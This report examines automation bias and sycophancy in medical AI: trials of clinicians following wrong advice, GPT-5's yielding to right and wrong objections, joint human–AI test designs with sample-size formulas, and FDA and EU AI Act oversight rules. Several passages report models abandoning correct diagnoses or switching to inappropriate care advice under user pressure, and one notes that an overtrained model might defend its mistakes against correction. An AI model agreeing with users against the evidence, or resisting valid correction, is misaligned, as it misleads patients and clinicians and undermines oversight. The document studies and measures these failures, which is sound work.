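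Some models already accept very few false claims. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, accepted fewer than 1% of those in Ping and colleagues' experiment. It also judged all the answers, which may have favoured it, although its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. But the experiment tested only false claims, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score on the claims made after a correct answer.

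Doctors need to be able to correct a model. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a physician corrected the model's error that a patient had a fever by pointing out that the temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). The model accepted the correction, but one trained too strongly against agreement might have defended its mistake.

Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave in less often to both right and wrong arguments when it used reasoning. The table uses the rates from their test to show what this would mean for 100 objections from doctors.

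| Objections that are right | Version of GPT-5 | Mistakes corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | without reasoning | 43 | 23 | +20 |
| 50 of 100 | with reasoning | 14 | 3 | +10 |
| 20 of 100 | without reasoning | 17 | 37 | −19 |
| 20 of 100 | with reasoning | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The version that gives in more easily gains more from objections if at least about 40% of them are right. Expert users might be right that often, but patients who diagnose themselves probably would not be. The same resistance to objections can therefore be too little for one group of users and too much for another. The calculation leaves out how often each version is right before anyone objects, and it treats the model's final answer as the outcome. A doctor can overrule a model that does not change its answer, but she may also drop a valid objection because of the model's resistance.

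### Which measures have the best evidence

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies, while many other factors had inconsistent effects. There is much less evidence that any measure prevents this harm. The table ranks the measures from best to least supported, but the ranking is a judgement because the studies measured different things.

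| Measure | Tested on | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| marking doubtful suggestions | physicians, written cases | 7.6 points better | one preprint, with planted errors |
| hiding advice likely to mislead | clinicians, written cases | part of the lost accuracy recovered | more missed treatments, and the software knew the right answers |
| asking the model first | models, and a sample from a physician trial | far less copying by the model | effect on doctors' decisions unknown |
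| answering first | mostly laboratory tasks | less automation bias in single decisions | failed in psychiatric decisions and can lose good advice |
| warnings | laypeople, laboratory task | 3 to 16 points fewer errors on mislabelled samples | inconsistent between experiments |
| instructions to the model | models, simulated patients | small gains | some instructions made models worse |
| explanations | laypeople and clinicians | no consistent benefit | can make wrong advice more convincing |
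| training clinicians | physicians, written cases | unknown | no untrained comparison group |
| training against sycophancy | no before-and-after test in medicine | unknown | may block valid corrections |

None of the results in the table comes from routine care. The closest evidence from real patients is ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's score. That arrangement does not reduce the number of radiologists needed, and the trial did not measure how radiologists at the consensus meeting responded to wrong scores.

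Doctors may also copy AI advice less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The paper presents this as strong evidence against direct copying. But the trial did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

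## How to test a human and an AI system together, and what the rules require

A hospital has to show doctors wrong advice to find out whether they would notice it. Testing the software alone is cheaper, but its accuracy doesn't predict the accuracy of the people who use it. In the trial with lay people described earlier, the chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in nearly every case, while the people who used them did so in about a third of cases.

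Suppose the software is right on a share a of cases. On those cases, a doctor would be right alone with probability h, and the correct advice fixes a share r of her mistakes. On the other cases, she would err alone at rate u, and her follow rate is f. Her accuracy with the software is then

a[h + (1 − h)r] + (1 − a)(1 − u)(1 − f)

A test of the software alone measures only a, the software's accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 80% of cases, whether or not the software gets them right, and correct advice fixes half of her mistakes. One system is right on 90% of cases, but its mistakes look plausible, and when it is wrong she abandons half of the answers she would have got right (a follow rate of 50%). With it, she is right on 85% of cases. Another system is right on only 85%, but its mistakes are easier to spot and her follow rate is 10%. With that one, she is right on 87%,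 so a hospital should buy the less accurate system.

### A joint test of readers and software

A test that measures both the benefit and the harm could run as follows:

1. Collect cases with a reference diagnosis that the software has not influenced, such as a biopsy result or the later course of the disease. Run the software on them and note where it is wrong.
2. Choose a test set that includes enough of these mistakes, especially on the kinds of patient for whom the software may be biased. If there are too few, plant wrong advice on similar cases.
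3. Have each reader judge half of the cases alone and the other half with the software. Swap the halves for every second reader, and vary which half comes first.
4. Record each decision, the reader's confidence and the time she took.
5. Compare the results separately for right and wrong advice, for each kind of case and for each level of experience.
6. Take the software away and have the readers judge some more cases alone.

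Real mistakes are better than planted ones, because a planted mistake may be more obvious than any the software would make. When the halves are swapped, some readers judge each case alone and others judge it with the software, so the difference can't come from harder cases or from seeing the same image twice. The final step tests for the lasting errors that Vicente and Matute found in the tissue experiments.

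The software's benefit is the change in accuracy between reading alone and reading with it on cases where its advice is right, and its harm is the change on cases where its advice is wrong. The earlier formula converts the harm into a follow rate. The hospital should report the benefit and harm separately, not averaged over the test set, because the test set contains far more software mistakes than ordinary work does. Suppose the software raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 25 when it is wrong. If half the advice in the test is wrong, average accuracy falls by 10 points. In a clinic where the software is wrong on 5% of cases, average accuracy rises by 3.5 points, but it still falls by 25 points for the kinds of patients the software always gets wrong.

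Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments on warnings included a group of 78 people who read the warning about AI errors but never saw a label, so any leaning this group showed towards one answer could not have come from the labels. They also randomly assigned participants to systems that wrongly called either healthy samples positive or diseased ones negative. The type of error made no significant difference to how people responded. Doctors may react differently because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, so a test of doctors working with AI should include both types of error.

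### How many wrong-advice cases a test needs

To detect a follow rate, researchers have to distinguish the error rate with wrong advice, e = u + (1 − u)f, from the error rate alone, u. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, they need about

n = 7.84 × [u(1 − u) + e(1 − e)] / (e − u)²

readings with the wrong advice and as many without it, where a reading is one person's decision on one case. The table assumes that readers working alone err on 20% of these cases.

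| Follow rate | Error rate with wrong advice | Readings needed with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 443 |
| 20% | 36% | 120 |
| 31% | 45% | 52 |
| 50% | 60% | 20 |

If a hospital tests software on 200 ordinary cases and the software is wrong on 5% of them, each reader sees wrong advice in at most 10 cases.

The formula treats all readings as independent, but a person who follows one wrong label will probably follow the next. In the second tissue experiment, the large spread between volunteers implies a correlation of about 0.63 between one volunteer's errors on any two critical samples. If each reader sees m pieces of wrong advice, the test needs 1 + (m − 1) × 0.63 times as many readings as the formula gives. To detect a follow rate of 20%, it would need 120 readers with one piece of wrong advice each, 98 with two each, or 80 with ten each.

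Showing each reader more wrong advice therefore only slightly reduces the number of readers needed, and it may make them more suspicious than they would be at work. Recruiting more readers and spreading the wrong advice over many different cases is better, because 120 readings of a single image would mostly show how misleading that image is. Doctors may differ less from each other than online volunteers do, so a study of doctors might need fewer readers.

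A non-significant result doesn't show that readers are safe. If 30 doctors each gave a correct answer and none changed it after seeing wrong advice, the true follow rate could still be about 10%.

### A matching test for sycophancy

The joint test assumes that the AI's advice doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion. If the doctor states an opinion before a language model answers, the hospital also has to test how that opinion changes the advice. Testers can give the model the same case in separate conversations and vary only what the user says. In one version, the user gives no opinion and neutrally asks the model to look again after it answers. In the others, the user responds to the answer with a right or a wrong diagnosis, each given once as a clinician and once as a lay person.

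| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| first answer and answer after a neutral follow-up | changes that occur in any longer conversation |
| neutral follow-up and wrong opinion | the pull of a wrong opinion |
| neutral follow-up and right opinion | willingness to accept a correction |
| clinician and lay person with the same opinion | the effect of the user's status |

Mishra and colleagues call the increase over the neutral follow-up the excess switch rate. Among the cases that the model first got right, it is

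(share wrong after the user's opinion) − (share wrong after a neutral follow-up)

Testers should calculate the same difference for corrections, among the cases the model first got wrong. Both scores would be zero for a model that never changes its answer and high for one that always agrees. A good model would give up few right answers and correct many wrong ones. Doctors often mention what they suspect at the outset, so testers should also put the opinion in the first message and compare the answer with the one the model gives to the case alone.

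Small design choices can change the result. A control that Fang and colleagues ran on GPT-5-mini showed that the clinician and the lay person have to use identical words apart from the description of who they are. The model should also have to name a diagnosis without a list of options, because a doctor in a clinic has no such list to offer. The seven models in Fang and colleagues' experiment were right on 76.9% of cases on average with answer options and on 57.0% without them.

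Testers who use another language model to mark the answers need to check its marking. When two resident physicians reviewed a sample of the diagnoses GPT-5-mini had marked for Fang and colleagues, they confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, although it rarely missed a valid one.

Testing one influence at a time can also miss a combined effect. In the caregiver experiment, the user's communication style had little effect on its own. But when caregivers who preferred worse care also stressed what they could realistically manage, GPT-5.6 Sol switched to inappropriate advice in 65.2% of cases, compared with 33.9% when they expressed only the preference. Conversations also diverge after the first reply, so Mishra and colleagues gave all the models the same conversation history in a further comparison. The preference for worse care still increased inappropriate advice in every model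 tested this way.

Measuring how much a model's agreement harms doctors' decisions requires a separate test, because neither the joint test nor the sycophancy test shows this. Doctors would record a diagnosis first, and the software would pass it to the model in a random half of cases. Researchers would then look only at the cases where the first diagnosis was wrong. If doctors kept their wrong diagnoses more often when the model had received them, the difference would measure the harm from sycophancy.

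### What American guidance asks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and in 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. The 6 January version had replaced guidance from 2022, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

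Exempt software may not analyse medical images or signals. The FDA counts X-rays and pathology slides as medical images, so software that interprets them remains a device. Exempt software must work with medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and give its recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not "rely primarily" on them. A language model that suggests diagnoses to doctors from symptoms and laboratory results could be exempt, but software that makes recommendations to patients is a device.

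The FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system", and distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore can't qualify for the exemption. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

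The FDA cites only one source for the effect of urgency, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists, a time limit had only a modest effect. People may also fail to check even when they have enough time, as the tissue experiments showed.

So that doctors can review the software's advice, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. The description should also identify groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely, which could help a doctor decide when to distrust it. But these recommendations are not binding, and the FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check whether doctors can really review the advice. A developer could meet all of these recommendations without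 measuring a follow rate.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that people may trust the output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias, and to "disregard, override or reverse" the output.

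Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the law requires only awareness of the bias. They also object that the provider has to enable this awareness, although the bias occurs in the hospital, where workload and working arrangements affect it. The hospital's own duty is to assign competent overseers. Enforcement would be difficult because an authority would have to prove that an overseer had relied too much on the system, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer.

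The tissue experiments support the first objection. Most of the volunteers who saw labels noticed mistakes in them, but the group still followed many of the wrong labels.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for medical systems. Such a rule would help less than it appears to if both people saw the system's answer first, because both could accept the same mistake.

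The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices are in the second group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, wanted lawmakers to put the AI requirements into the existing medical device laws instead of creating parallel duties.

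Under the original schedule, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council changed the dates in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explaining that the technical standards companies need to comply with the rules were late. They also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and organisations that use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The Commission may also limit some of the high-risk requirements for a product if other laws already protect people equally well.

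### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often can't provide the oversight that such policies require. The requirement then does harm itself by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a regulator would accept diagnostic software without a human check only if it erred on at most 2% of cases. With a human check, the regulator assumes that doctors will catch 80% of the software's mistakes, because they are right on 80% of cases when they work alone, so it accepts software that errs on 10%. But if the doctors' follow rate is 31%, they catch only 55% of the mistakes, and 4.5% of all patients get a wrong diagnosis that started with the software, more than twice the 2% the regulator intended to allow.

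Oversight can be designed and measured. The doctors in the example still catch more than half of the mistakes, so the error is in the assumed 80%, which a joint test would have corrected. Hospitals can also change when doctors see the AI system's result. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms before they could see it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and the organisations that use their systems accountable. Those standards are delayed, which leaves time to do this.

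Green's own proposal is close to this reply. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants democratic review before they adopt it. A measured follow rate is evidence of that kind. The remaining dispute is about what to do when nobody has such evidence. Vicente and Matute note that the law does not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires, and that it isn't yet clear from research when supervision works.

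Medicine is one of the easier fields in which to get this evidence, because a biopsy or the course of a disease often shows who was right. Someone who reviews an asylum recommendation may never find out. For decisions like that, researchers can't calculate a follow rate, but they can still measure whether the system makes people treat similar cases differently, as Adam and colleagues did with the crisis hotline. Green's case against relying on a human check is stronger for these decisions. For hospitals, the case for requiring a joint test before purchase is stronger than the case for abandoning the human check, provided that they repeat the test when the software or the staff change.
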